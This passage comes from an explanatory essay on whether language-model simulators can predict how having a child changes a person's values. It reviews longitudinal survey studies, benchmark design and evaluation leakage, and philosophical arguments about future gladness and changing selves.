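A simulator that predicted no change would seem very accurate at three months and inaccurate at ten years. The early figures are uncertain because neither the immediate fall nor the first-year adjustment was statistically significant. The ten-year figure assumes that trust keeps rising in a straight line, and there were few people to test this on. Only 22 of the 387 parents answered the trust question in all 12 surveys, some of which took place before the birth.

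The best of these dates depends on the purpose. If Ruth wants to know how she will feel about returning to work, one year may be more useful than ten. The sealed predictions should therefore specify a date. Predicting answers at several dates would be a harder test, since the simulator would have to distinguish a temporary change from a lasting one.

The longer researchers wait, the fewer people remain. Bardi and colleagues' studies lost more than half of their participants within two years:

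| | First survey | Included in the analysis | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police recruits | 81 | 39 | 9 months |
| Psychology students | 308 | 131 | 2 years |
| Business students | 319 | 65 | 2 years |
| Polish migrants | 418 | 151 | 18 months |

The analysis of migrants also left out 40 people who answered the last survey but had returned to Poland. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of adapting to life in Britain, but someone deciding whether to emigrate also needs to know about the people who went home.

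Bardi and colleagues compared the people who stayed in each study with those who dropped out, and found few differences in their starting values. This is a useful check, but it can't show whether the two groups later changed in the same way. Suppose 100 new parents all start with the same security score. Life goes smoothly for 60 of them, and their scores rise by 0.2. The other 40 have a hard time, and their scores rise by 0.8. The true average change is 0.44. If 48 of the first group and 16 of the second answer the final survey, the measured average is only 0.35, even though those who answered and those who dropped out had the same starting scores.

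If the researchers know which parents had a hard time, they can give more weight to the 16 of them who answered and recover the correct average. Otherwise, they could make a much greater effort to reach a random sample of the parents who dropped out, for example by offering a short telephone interview. A simulator's makers have a particular reason to do this, because parents with orderly lives may be easier to reach and easier to predict.

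### What a benchmark dataset would need

A dataset good enough to test Ruth's simulator would have these features:

- **An early start.** Participants answer at least two surveys before they decide whether to have a child. They say how much they want one, and they deposit the diaries and messages that simulators will use.
- **A relevant comparison group.** It includes people who wanted a child or were undecided, and who answer on the same dates as the parents.
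- **One questionnaire throughout.** It has at least three or four portraits for each value, and none of them mentions children. Some participants repeat it after two weeks.
- **Checks for response shift.** Everyone rates the same fictional people each time. A random subsample also rates their earlier selves and explains some of their answers in an interview.
- **Several follow-ups.** Three months, one year, three years and ten years would cover both early and lasting changes.
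- **A plan for people who leave.** Researchers keep following those who separate, move abroad or stop answering the full survey, and record what has happened to them.

If money were short, we would reduce the number of participants before giving up the early surveys or the comparison group. A larger sample reduces random error, but it would not remove the trend that made up half of the apparent effect in the example.

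By the ten-year follow-up, the simulator that made the original predictions will be long out of date. Researchers could still run newer simulators on the original diaries if the later answers have stayed private. They would also need to check that the newer simulators had not been trained on participants' later online posts that revealed how their lives turned out.

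## How model simulations compare with people's later answers

None of the studies reviewed compares a person's simulated values with their actual values after a specific event, such as having a child. Researchers have run easier tests of whether language models can predict change. Some compare a model's predictions with the same people's later answers, whether or not they went through a particular event. Others look at how a whole group changes, or check whether invented people change in the ways published research has found in real people. Most of the tests concern opinions, personality traits or general survey questions rather than values.

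### Predicting the same person's later answers

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) used Americans' Changing Lives, which surveyed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The models predicted a person's answer to a question in 2019 from that person's answers to the first five surveys, including earlier answers to the same question. The fifth survey was in 2011, so the models were predicting eight years ahead. The surveys cover social, economic and psychological aspects of people's lives, not values in particular.

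The best of 35 models, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65 per cent of the time. Ziems and colleagues also estimated how much more accurate larger models would be. They measured how prediction error fell across 85 small models as training computing power increased, then used the 35 larger models to convert error into accuracy. On this estimate, raising accuracy by five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power, and accuracy would never exceed 77 per cent. The projection extends far beyond the models tested, none of which had more than 70 billion parameters. It also covers only base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to follow instructions or reason. Ziems and colleagues don't expect it to hold for the leading reasoning models.

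The main results don't include a no-change baseline, so the 65 per cent is hard to interpret. Suppose 60 out of 100 people gave the same answer in 2011 and 2019. Copying everyone's 2011 answer would score 60 per cent. A model that scored 65 per cent might have been right about 58 of the people who stayed the same and only 7 of the 40 who changed. If 70 people had stayed the same, copying would have scored 70 per cent, which is better than the model.

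Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested newer models on a Dutch panel. They gave GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 information from before 2023 about 500 people, and had the models predict their 2023 answers to a set of regular questions about health, work, family, politics, values and personality. GPT 5.4 matched 48 per cent of the answers when given only the question, 51 per cent when also given 34 background facts, such as age and household composition, and 53 per cent when a summary of the person's survey history and their most relevant earlier answers were added. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 54 per cent.

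The models did better at matching the overall spread of answers, and values were among the subjects where they came closest. But the spread would still match if a simulator swapped Ruth's answers with her neighbour's. The test also doesn't measure change, because the models never saw people's earlier answers to the same regular questions.

Those earlier answers would probably have helped a great deal. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), 2,057 people answered questions twice, about four weeks apart. The 49 questions analysed either asked for opinions on policy or came from psychology experiments. The researchers subtracted the average answer to each question, which left only each person's difference from the average. If the average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 and Ruth answers 80 and then 76, she is 20 points above average the first time and 16 the second.

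About 61 per cent of the variation in these differences was stable over the four weeks, and the rest was noise. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, rather than due to some people giving higher answers to everything. A person's earlier answer recovered 58 per cent of this question-specific part. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about 10 per cent when given a long description of the person but not their earlier answer.

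The records contained more information than the model used. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, explained 15 per cent of the variation in people's differences from the average using the same records, while the model explained 5 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the regression had also learned from other people's answers to the question. The model did much better on people's support for policies than on other subjects. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the records lacked relevant information about those other subjects or the model failed to use it.

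Some high accuracy figures are weak evidence that a model can predict how individuals differ. Agents that Park and colleagues built from material including two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. On a similar measure in another dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that a language model reached 89 per cent of people's own accuracy, while giving everyone the average answer to each question reached 93 per cent. The average beat the model in all four datasets Ahn and colleagues examined, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100.

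The makers of Ruth's simulator would have her first questionnaire, which is a better guide to her than most of these models had to the people they simulated. It would become less accurate over three years, especially if parenthood changed her a great deal. Ahn and colleagues' four-week gap involved no particular event, so their results show how well models identify differences between people, but not how well they predict change.

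### Predicting how a group changes

*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called LifeMem. It is closer to Ruth's simulator because it gives a model the events of a person's life in order. LifeMem keeps these events in a searchable list and trains a small add-on to the model for each person, which it updates after every survey. The researchers simulated 100 people who had answered 15 waves of Understanding Society, a British panel study, and compared the simulated changes of opinion with the real ones.

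Their measure of change counts how often answers move from each option to each other option between one survey and the next, and compares the overall pattern with the real one. Zero would be a perfect match:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile only | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.347 |
| Random events | 0.380 | 0.392 | 0.347 |
| The person's own events, without the add-on | 0.359 | 0.384 | 0.341 |
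| Full LifeMem | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0.306 |

The full system did better than the random-event control with all three models, though the difference was not statistically significant for Ministral. The control appears to lack the trained add-on, so the third row is a fairer comparison. In that row, using a person's own events instead of random ones improved the score by only 0.006 to 0.021. Most of the full system's advantage came from the add-on, which was also trained on the person's own events. A control with an add-on trained on someone else's events would show how much the person's own events matter.

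This measure can't show whether the right people changed. LifeMem's input also includes events up to and including the survey it is predicting, so it is not forecasting. The input to Ruth's simulator would include the birth of her child but not her son's winter in hospital.

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, tested predictions of values for groups rather than individuals. They used the World Values Survey, which questions different people each time about subjects such as religion, trust and politics, and divided respondents into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups by sex, age, education and income. They trained models on changes between the survey's fifth and sixth waves. They then gave the models each group's most common answers from 2011–12, along with major events between that wave and the next, and had the models predict the group's most common answers in 2017–18.

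On questions that also appeared in the training data, Qwen3-14B had the best score for China, about 82 per cent, and GLM4-9B had the best for the United States, about 80 per cent. Without the training, the earlier answers or the events, the same models scored 60 and 54 per cent. But the main results don't include the score for repeating the 2011–12 answers. That score could be high even where opinions shifted, since "agree" would still be the most common answer if support for a statement fell from 70 to 55 per cent.

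Choosing suitable events mattered, but less than a comparison with random events suggests. Using models without the extra training, Pi and colleagues got these scores:

| | China (Qwen3-14B) | United States (GLM4-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Three relevant events | 72 | 61 |
| No events | 67 | 58 |
| Three random events | 50 | 44 |

Relevant events raised the score by only 3 to 5 points, whereas random ones lowered it by 14 to 18. Most of the gap between the two therefore comes from random events lowering the score. Researchers who use a random-event control should also report results without any events.

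*Simulating Values*, a chapter of the single-author web book *Society in Silico*, used GPT-4o to forecast the 2024 averages for 17 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, from results up to 2021. The average error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for straight-line extrapolation of each trend and 10.6 for the historical average. The chapter reports a 2.2-fold improvement over extrapolation, but the improvement was 1.5-fold over extrapolation and 2.2-fold over the historical average.

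All three methods missed what the author describes as a fall in acceptance of same-sex relations from 72 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2024. The author is not sure whether opinions moved that far or a change in the survey's methods contributed. Either way, a national forecast would be a weak guide to Ruth's later values, because national averages can change as younger people replace older ones, even if nobody changes their mind.

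### Checking invented people against published research

Researchers can test a simulator without following people over time if earlier studies have measured the average effect of an event. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for personality traits with the BFI-Adapt benchmark. They invented 100 people who varied in sex, region and personality. Each model answered a standard personality questionnaire as one of these people, read about a life event, wrote a reflection on it and answered the questionnaire again. They repeated this for 11 events with 11 models, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

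Earlier research gave a definite expected direction for 27 combinations of event and trait. Taking the median across the models, 14 matched and 13 went the other way, which is about what tossing a coin would achieve. These are some of the results:

| Event and trait | Expected direction | Personas that rose (%) | Personas that fell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, conscientiousness | Up | 69 | 5 |
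| Retirement, conscientiousness | Down | 64 | 7 |
| Birth of a child, extraversion | Down | 23 | 33 |
| Birth of a child, conscientiousness | Down | 33 | 22 |
| Birth of a child, openness | No strong change | 21 | 49 |

All 11 models reversed the expected effect of retirement, perhaps because they tend to raise conscientiousness whatever happens. In the full results, more personas gained conscientiousness than lost it after each of the 11 events, including unemployment and chronic illness. More personas lost openness than gained it after every event. The tendency to raise conscientiousness may be the only reason the models got promotion right. A developer could check for such a tendency by comparing the simulated effect of a birth with the simulated effects of unrelated events.

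Some of the errors may be in BFI-Adapt's expected directions rather than in the models. For example, Haehner and colleagues' much larger study of seven panels found that openness fell slightly in the first two years after people had a child. The expected result in BFI-Adapt is no strong change, so a model would get no credit for predicting a fall. The personas also answer immediately after reading about an event, whereas people in studies often answer a year or more after living through one.

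Several checks suggest that the simulated changes are more than random noise. When eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, answered the questionnaire twice without any event, their trait scores moved by an average of 0.03 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale. With an event and a reflection, they moved by 0.10 to 0.24 points. Rewording the events usually left the direction of change the same. However, changes in the personas' trait scores barely predicted changes in their choices in short scenarios, with correlations of 0.11 at most, so a persona that began to describe itself as more conscientious did not reliably start choosing the conscientious option.

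*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) covers much shorter periods. One model wrote stories about six working days in the lives of 300 invented employees. Another 36 models then read the stories and rated how engaged and creative each employee felt every day, how much they trusted their team and how safe they felt taking risks with colleagues. The analysis covers the 34 that finished.

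These models usually reproduced the direction of published relationships. Links between personality and a person's average state, such as more conscientious employees being more engaged, had the expected direction 84 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement was probably built in, since the researchers used published links to set each employee's usual level. They did not build in links between a day's circumstances and that day's feelings, which had the expected direction 73 per cent of the time. But those daily correlations were only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in studies of people.

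Each model's ratings were very consistent when repeated, and different prompts did not strengthen the correlations, so careless rating is unlikely to explain the weak correlations. The stories themselves may have been too vague. All the models read the same stories, and if one included little detail about a stressful day, even an excellent simulator would miss that day's effect.

### Simulated people vary too little

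Real parents vary widely in how they react to having a child, but simulated people often vary much less than real people. In three of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, the standard deviation of the models' answers to a typical question was between 49 and 63 per cent of the standard deviation of people's answers. The exception was a set of four political questions, where the models' answers varied nearly as much as people's.

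Models can also exaggerate differences between groups and understate differences within them. In the LifeMem study, Llama-3.1-8B answered the World Values Survey as 2,000 real respondents, using their demographic profiles. The real answers of low, middle and high socioeconomic groups overlapped almost completely, but the simulated answers formed visibly separate clusters. A simulator with this fault might treat Ruth as a typical woman of her age and income and miss what is unusual about her.

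In BFI-Adapt, the personas' changes after an event typically had a standard deviation of 0.19 points. Wang and colleagues compare this with 0.5 to 0.8 points in people, but the human range appears to describe how much people's trait scores differ, not how much they change. If trait scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, with the reliability of 0.80 and stability of 0.65 from the earlier example, true changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.38. On those assumptions, the simulated changes vary about half as much as real ones, whereas the original comparison implies a third or a quarter as much.

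They also report that only 11 to 16 per cent of the personas' changes fell within the usual human range for an average effect. A low share would be expected even for real people, because individuals vary widely around an average. On the same assumptions, only about 7 to 11 per cent of real people's changes would fall within that range, depending on whether measurement error is included.

When a simulator gives Ruth a range of possible outcomes, too little variation can lead her to underestimate the chance of a large change. Suppose the importance of security rises by an average of 0.1 standard deviations among new parents, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.55 around that average. If changes follow a bell curve, about 23 per cent of parents will see a rise of more than 0.5 standard deviations. A simulator with the right average but a standard deviation of only 0.2 would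 put the chance at about 2 per cent.

Simulated answers can vary too much to predict individuals well even when they vary too little to represent a population, because the best predictions vary less than the outcomes. In Ahn and colleagues' largest comparison of models, GPT-4.1's answers varied 63 per cent as much as people's, but the correlation with how individuals differed from the average was only about 0.24. With a correlation that low, the best predictions would vary only 24 per cent as much as people's answers. Even if the model got every question's average right, its mean squared error would be about 10 per cent higher than if it predicted the average for everyone. Shrinking its predictions towards the average would make the error about 6 per cent lower than that baseline.

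Training a model on people's answers can make its answers vary more, closer to how much people's do, without improving its predictions. After such training, the spread of GPT-4.1's answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the spread of people's answers, but the model captured less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people as it had before.

### When the model already knows the outcome

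Leakage occurs when a model has already read about the outcome it is supposed to predict. Pi and colleagues' models, for example, came out years after the 2017–18 surveys, so they may have learned from articles about the results, and their accuracy could come partly from memory. Leakage is more likely for national results that newspapers report than for one panel member's answers. It can also affect tests against published research, since a model may have read the studies that supplied the expected answers. Matching those answers would not show that the model could predict the effect of an event nobody has studied.

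Researchers can look for leakage by changing the names, places and dates in a real event while keeping everything that should affect people's answers. If accuracy then falls, say from 80 to 60 per cent, the model was probably relying on what it had read about the original event. Jang and colleagues did a small version of this test when they gave the South Korean nuclear plant a fictional name.

Researchers can also replace the event with an invented one. They have no real outcome to compare with the new prediction, but it should differ from the original if the event matters. If a simulator predicts that Ruth will value security more after having a child, and predicts the same after she wins an invented gardening prize, it is probably not simulating the effect of parenthood.

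Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried something similar with a panel that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. The models had to predict social judgements that the participants made in the tenth survey, and the researchers varied the date and the events that the models read about, some of which were fabricated. Accuracy barely moved for three of the models:

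- DeepSeek V4-Flash scored between 76.5 and 77.0 per cent;
- Gemma-4-31B-it scored between 78.4 and 78.8 per cent;
- Qwen 3.5 Plus scored between 76.7 and 77.1 per cent.

A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, did somewhat worse when given a past date or fabricated events. The models usually recognised the date and events they were given, although some answers mentioned the Black Lives Matter protests or the presidential election.

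These results provide little evidence that the first three models were accurate because they had memorized information about that period. The results also suggest that the models made little use of the events. The models could have reached about the same accuracy from stable facts about each person and the usual answer to each question. Making little use of events would be a serious weakness in Ruth's simulator, which is meant to predict the effect of an event.

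Sealed forecasts offer better protection, because nobody can have written about an outcome that hasn't happened yet. To avoid a long wait, researchers can use a model whose training ended before the later survey, provided they also switch off its internet access. The General Social Survey forecast may come close to meeting these conditions. According to its author, the 2024 results came out late that year, several months after OpenAI first released GPT-4o, though later versions of the model had newer training data.

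### The test that is still missing

Each study covers only part of what Ruth needs to know:

| | Whose answers | What they measure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziems and colleagues | Same people, 8 years later | General survey answers | None in particular |
| Jia and colleagues | Same people, 2023 | Survey answers, including values | None in particular |
| Ahn and colleagues | Same people, 4 weeks later | Opinions and experiments | None |
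| Zhang and Ma | Same people, during the pandemic | Social judgements | COVID-19 |
| LifeMem | 100 people, scored as a group | Opinions | Many events combined |
| Pi and colleagues | Groups of different people | Social values | National news |
| Society in Silico | National averages | Social attitudes | None in particular |
| BFI-Adapt | Invented people | Personality traits | 11 life events |
| Vaid and Whillans | Invented people | Feelings at work | Daily events |

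The results may also not hold for the best current models. The newest OpenAI model named in the tests against the same people's later answers is GPT-5.4, and BFI-Adapt used GPT-5.5 only for its extra checks, with reasoning switched off. The available comparisons don't show that newer or larger models are always better. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the difference between people than GPT-4.1 did. Vaid and Whillans found that larger models were no better at reproducing how much feelings vary from day to day. But neither result shows how well a newer reasoning model would do given Ruth's diaries and her first questionnaire.

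Researchers could run a first version of the missing test with existing panel data. The Dutch panel that Jia and colleagues used repeats questions about values and records who lives in each household. A team could select people who had their first child between two surveys and give a model everything they had said beforehand, including their answers about values. The only later information the team would give the model is that a child had been born. The team would then score the model's predictions and the simple forecasts described earlier against the parents' later answers.

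Researchers who use a model to simulate how having a child changes people's values should run it again without the birth, and once more with an unrelated invented event. If the predictions were equally accurate all three times, they would reflect something about the people but nothing useful about the effect of having a child.

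## Whether being glad afterwards shows that the later values are better

Suppose a simulator passes every test described so far. It correctly predicts that three years after having a child, Ruth will put benevolence first and be glad she became a mother. The accuracy of this prediction doesn't show that she should have the child, or that her later ranking of values is better than her present one, because a simulator can correctly predict what someone will value even if the new values are worse than the old ones.

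### From "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it"

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), starts with an ordinary choice between working on a paper and going to see a film. If she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she concludes that she should work. Being glad of a choice here means preferring what happened, all things considered, to what would have happened otherwise, so an unhappy mother can still be glad that she had her child.

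Harman suggests that this reasoning may rely on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes two things:

- She will reasonably prefer it in the future.
- She won't be in a worse epistemic or evaluative position then, which roughly means that she won't be worse informed or worse at judging what is valuable.

For Ruth, the full argument would go like this:

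1. Ruth will reasonably prefer having had a child.
2. She won't be in a worse position to judge then than she is now.
3. So she should already prefer having a child.
4. So she should have one.

Strictly, the argument works only if Ruth has already decided to have the child, because otherwise she can't be sure she will ever have the later preference.

The principle resembles a more familiar one about beliefs. If you know that tomorrow you will reasonably be 90 per cent sure of something, and will be no worse informed than you are today, then arguably you should treat your future self as an expert and be 90 per cent sure of it now.

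The two conditions exclude some obvious mistakes. In one of Harman's cases, a drug would lead you to make choices that seriously harm you, but you would be happy with them and unreasonably glad that you took it. In another, you would return from an expensive expedition convinced that you had made an important discovery, but only because of misleading evidence.

Other cases meet both conditions, and Harman thinks the reasoning still fails. In one, a fourteen-year-old is considering having a baby. She knows a baby would make a good education and a fulfilling career harder to achieve. She also knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited, because then this child would never have existed. She might later admit her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still be glad that she didn't. Her later preference would be reasonable and well informed, but she should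 clearly wait.

Harman's other main example is about parents who can choose whether to cure their baby's deafness. If they don't, their son's friendships, interests and character will develop partly around being deaf. They will love the man he becomes and won't wish he had turned out completely different, so they will be glad they didn't cure him, and he will probably be glad too. Harman thinks they should still choose the cure. She accepts that this is controversial, but her argument against the principle needs only the weaker claim that their future gladness doesn't oblige them to refuse the cure.

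Harman argues that it can be reasonable to prefer that someone you love exists, or has become the person they are, even if you recognise that things would have gone better otherwise. This is her reply to anyone who would defend the principle by calling these later preferences unreasonable, on the grounds that people should always prefer whatever would have been better. Desires differ from beliefs in this respect, because beliefs should match the truth, which stays the same, while what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love. The fourteen-year-old doesn't yet have a child to love, so that love can't be a reason for her now.

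Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime is closer to what a values questionnaire measures. Someone who likes challenging authority and doesn't mind being a bit lazy knows that the army would make them tougher and more respectful of authority, and that they would come to value these changes. Joining doesn't create a new person for them to love, but Harman still thinks their future approval is not a good reason to join, because people can reasonably be attached to who they have become, and the recruit hasn't become that person yet.

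### People who would be glad either way

If the fourteen-year-old waits until her twenties, she will have a different child, love him and be glad that she waited. The same reasoning therefore supports both having a baby now and waiting. Similarly, Ruth's simulator could easily predict, correctly in both cases, that she would be glad to have had her child if she became a mother and glad of the life she had kept if she didn't.

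Harman argues that someone in this position can still choose wrongly. She thinks it would be unreasonable for the fourteen-year-old to have a baby now, because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited. Choosing whichever option would leave someone more glad doesn't solve this problem. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and a career and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary decides against it, she will be mildly glad she was prudent. If she has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable. A simulator that compared how glad she would be in each case would recommend having the child.

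The same difficulty arises when people judge their own values. A mother who puts benevolence first will probably approve of that ranking, and Ruth would probably approve of hers if she had no children and still put self-direction first. People usually approve of their own ranking when they judge it by the values they already hold.

### When gladness is evidence

Harman doesn't reject this kind of reasoning altogether. When she is deciding whether to work on her paper, a single fact, that the evening would be better spent working, explains both why she should work and why she will be glad. Her gladness is a sign that she chose well, though it isn't what makes the choice right. She lists four things that can stop gladness from being a good sign:

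- It would be unreasonable.
- It would come from misleading evidence.
- It would come from love for, or attachment to, someone.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

The third applies to almost every parent. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose having a child would be a good choice for 60 per cent of people like Ruth, and that 99 per cent of those for whom it was a good choice are glad afterwards, as are 95 per cent of those for whom it was a bad one. Learning that Ruth will be glad then raises the probability that it is a good choice for her only from 60 to 61 per cent. Now suppose that, for some other kind of choice, 95 per cent of people are glad after a good one and 20 per cent after a bad one. Starting from the same 60 per cent, learning that she will be glad would raise the probability to 88 per cent.

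### Looking at every relevant future

Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks Harman's list excludes too much. Parents often justify piano lessons by saying that their child will be glad of them one day. Harman's account would not allow this justification if the lessons shape the child's character. Howard thinks this kind of reasoning goes wrong when it considers only one future, which can happen even when nobody's character changes. For example, someone who could either work on a paper or see an old friend may be glad whichever they do.

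Howard mainly discusses decisions that people make for others, and asks whether a decision is morally permissible, not whether it is best. She proposes that a decision is justified if the person it affects would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. If the person would be glad of either option, but would clearly be reasonable in being glad of only one, that option is the justified one, other things being equal.

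One of her examples comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling, who reported that an old French clown had blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood, so that he would walk comically. Another is Milo, a boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. Her approach gives these results:

| Decision | Attitude if they do it | Attitude if they don't | What follows |
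|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the paper instead of seeing a film | Glad | Regret | Work |
| Break the son's legs | Glad, but perhaps only because he has few other options | Reasonably glad | Don't |
| Give a deaf baby a cochlear implant | Reasonably glad | Reasonably glad | Nothing |
| Send Milo to school | Regret | Regret | Nothing |

Howard doesn't compare how glad people would be, because the decision shapes the values they would judge it by. When these attitudes don't settle the matter, she says, people have to keep deliberating on other grounds.

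This clearly improves on considering one future alone, and it gives a simulator's makers a reason to simulate Ruth both with and without a child. But many people considering parenthood will probably fall in the third row. Harman had considered a similar principle and worried that it might fail if some experiences create reasonable aversions, just as others create reasonable attachments. Someone could then reasonably regret a right choice. She couldn't find a clear example and left the question open.

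### Parents who love the child they have

If Ruth ignores her own predicted gladness and asks parents whether having a child made their lives better, their answers could be distorted in the same way. A father may instead ask himself whether he wishes his daughter didn't exist, find the idea horrible, and so report that his life is better for having her.

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) accepts that this can make parents' testimony misleading, but says some of it is still useful. She suggests asking people the reasons for their judgement. If a mother's main reason is that she wouldn't otherwise have had her son, Ruth should doubt that the mother is comparing the two lives. If the mother describes what she gained, what she lost and what she would probably have done without a child, her answer is better evidence. A parent can also distinguish the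 two questions herself, and say that she shouldn't have had a child so young but is glad that she did.

Researchers could copy this by asking parents separately whether they are glad and what they gained and lost. This would catch parents who openly confuse the two. It would be less likely to catch those who have unconsciously found good reasons to be content, as people often do with choices they can't reverse.

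### Adaptive preferences

People can also approve of their situation because they have learned to make the best of it. Philosophers define such adaptive preferences differently. For Jon Elster, as Howard explains, they form unconsciously when someone's options shrink and the person comes to prefer something still available. Martha Nussbaum adds that what the person comes to prefer must be worse than what they gave up. For Serene Khader, an adaptive preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and is one we would expect to change in better conditions.

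These definitions require different evidence about Miriam, who now puts security first and self-direction ninth. On Elster's account, her ranking is adaptive if she unknowingly stopped valuing independence because she could no longer have it. Nussbaum's account also requires a judgement that what she now prefers is worse. Khader's account implies that self-direction would become more important to her again if she could pay the rent and sleep through the night, and researchers could check whether it does.

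Howard uses Elster's definition because it doesn't require anyone to decide which life is better. The clown's father thinks clowning is the best profession, so he won't accept that his son would be worse off as a clown. But he has to admit that breaking his son's legs would reduce the boy's options. He therefore can't tell whether his son's later gladness would be real approval or a way of coping.

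The definition may be too broad for parenthood. Having a child takes options away from almost everyone, so if losing options were enough to discredit a change in values, hardly any parent's later values would count. Elster's account also requires the loss to have caused the change, and a questionnaire can't show that it did.

### When dismissing people's testimony is the mistake

The idea of adaptive preferences can also become an excuse for ignoring people. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues against treating a deaf person's preference for her own life as adaptive. Similarly, Howard thinks parents who decide against an implant can reasonably hold that being deaf makes some goals harder to reach without ruling them out. When deafness rules something out, the cause is often how other people treat deaf people, not deafness itself. Howard cites Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts,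 as a place where being deaf was not a disability for more than two centuries.

Those who doubt what disabled or ill people report often rely instead on what healthy people imagine. Villiger quotes Carel, Kidd and Pettigrew's observation that people with conditions such as paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people who imagine having them. This could be because patients have adapted, because they now use the rating scale differently, or because healthy people imagine these conditions inaccurately. The dialysis study described earlier supports the last explanation, since healthy people expected patients' mood to be much worse than it was. An outsider who dismisses a patient's answer as adaptation may therefore be replacing it with a less accurate one.

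Harman tries to avoid this mistake without treating gladness as proof. She argues that a deaf woman who is glad to be deaf isn't deceiving herself, and that the woman's preference is fully reasonable. In Harman's view, the preference still doesn't show that being deaf is as good as being hearing, because the woman could reasonably prefer her own life even if being deaf were worse. This is more respectful than calling her preference adaptive, but it doesn't support Harman's further claim that being deaf is worse. Harman argues for that claim separately, saying that deafness limits people's lives in ways its benefits don't outweigh. Howard objects that this comparison needs a much fuller defence.

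A simulator's developers would make the same mistake with parents if they treated every parent's contentment as adaptation and corrected for it. They would replace parents' values with what childless people expect parents to value.

### Judging each life by the person who leads it

One could try to take both sets of values into account instead of asking which is better. Krister Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and married if she doesn't. He argues that we should count only how she would feel about each life while leading it.

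On this view, Ruth should compare how she would feel about being a mother if she had a child with how she would feel about being childless if she didn't. Suppose a simulator correctly predicted that she would rate her life at 7 as a mother and at 6 without a child. Motherhood would then be better for her, even if the childless Ruth would have hated the idea. This assumes that she would use the rating scale the same way in both lives, which response shift makes doubtful.

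Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies a similar rule to different periods of one life and calls it diagonalism, after the diagonal of a table like this one:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude when young | **4** | 1 |
| Attitude when old | 1 | **2** |

The young person favours youth, and the old person favours old age. Under the rule, only the two numbers in bold count, so youth was the better period. An advantage is that nobody has to judge a life they can't understand. This avoids much of the difficulty that Sobel raised for ideal advisors, who have to take in every life at once. The rule is controversial, and Moreno uses Bykvist's table to argue against it in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (2025).

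Diagonalism doesn't distinguish learning from adaptation. Someone who took Harman's drug might rate her ruined life at 9. Bykvist sets such cases aside by assuming that a person's attitudes at each time are equally autonomous, rational and informed. He also points out that idealizing people's attitudes wouldn't remove the problem of change, because what someone would want with full information depends on who they are at the time.

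### Giving each self a weight

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Pettigrew had spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that doing so might change his values. He proposes taking a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome, and choosing the option with the highest expected average. His 2021 article of the same name, for the website Open for Debate, compares the present self to someone who makes decisions for a group and will soon hand over to a successor. He says it owes future selves some consideration because the decision affects them, and owes past selves some if they made sacrifices for the present self.

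His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. Police work wouldn't suit her present values, but she expects to value conformity more once she is in the job. Pettigrew suggests these numbers for how much each self would value each career:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
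| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The weights add up to 1, so conservation is worth 6 whatever they are. If the future police officer gets a weight of w, police work is worth:

2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w

Police work is worth more than 6 only if w is above 1/4. It is worth 5.2 with a weight of 0.2, and 6.8 with a weight of 0.3. The result also depends heavily on how the future Aneri would rate her job. If she rated it 7 instead of 18, the weight would have to be above 0.8.

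Pettigrew bases the change in Aneri's values on research by Bardi and colleagues, which he reads as showing that police training causes this change. But the recruits in that study valued conformity from the start and showed no significant change. The example still works as a thought experiment, but someone like Aneri, who doesn't yet value conformity very highly, shouldn't rely on the job to change her.

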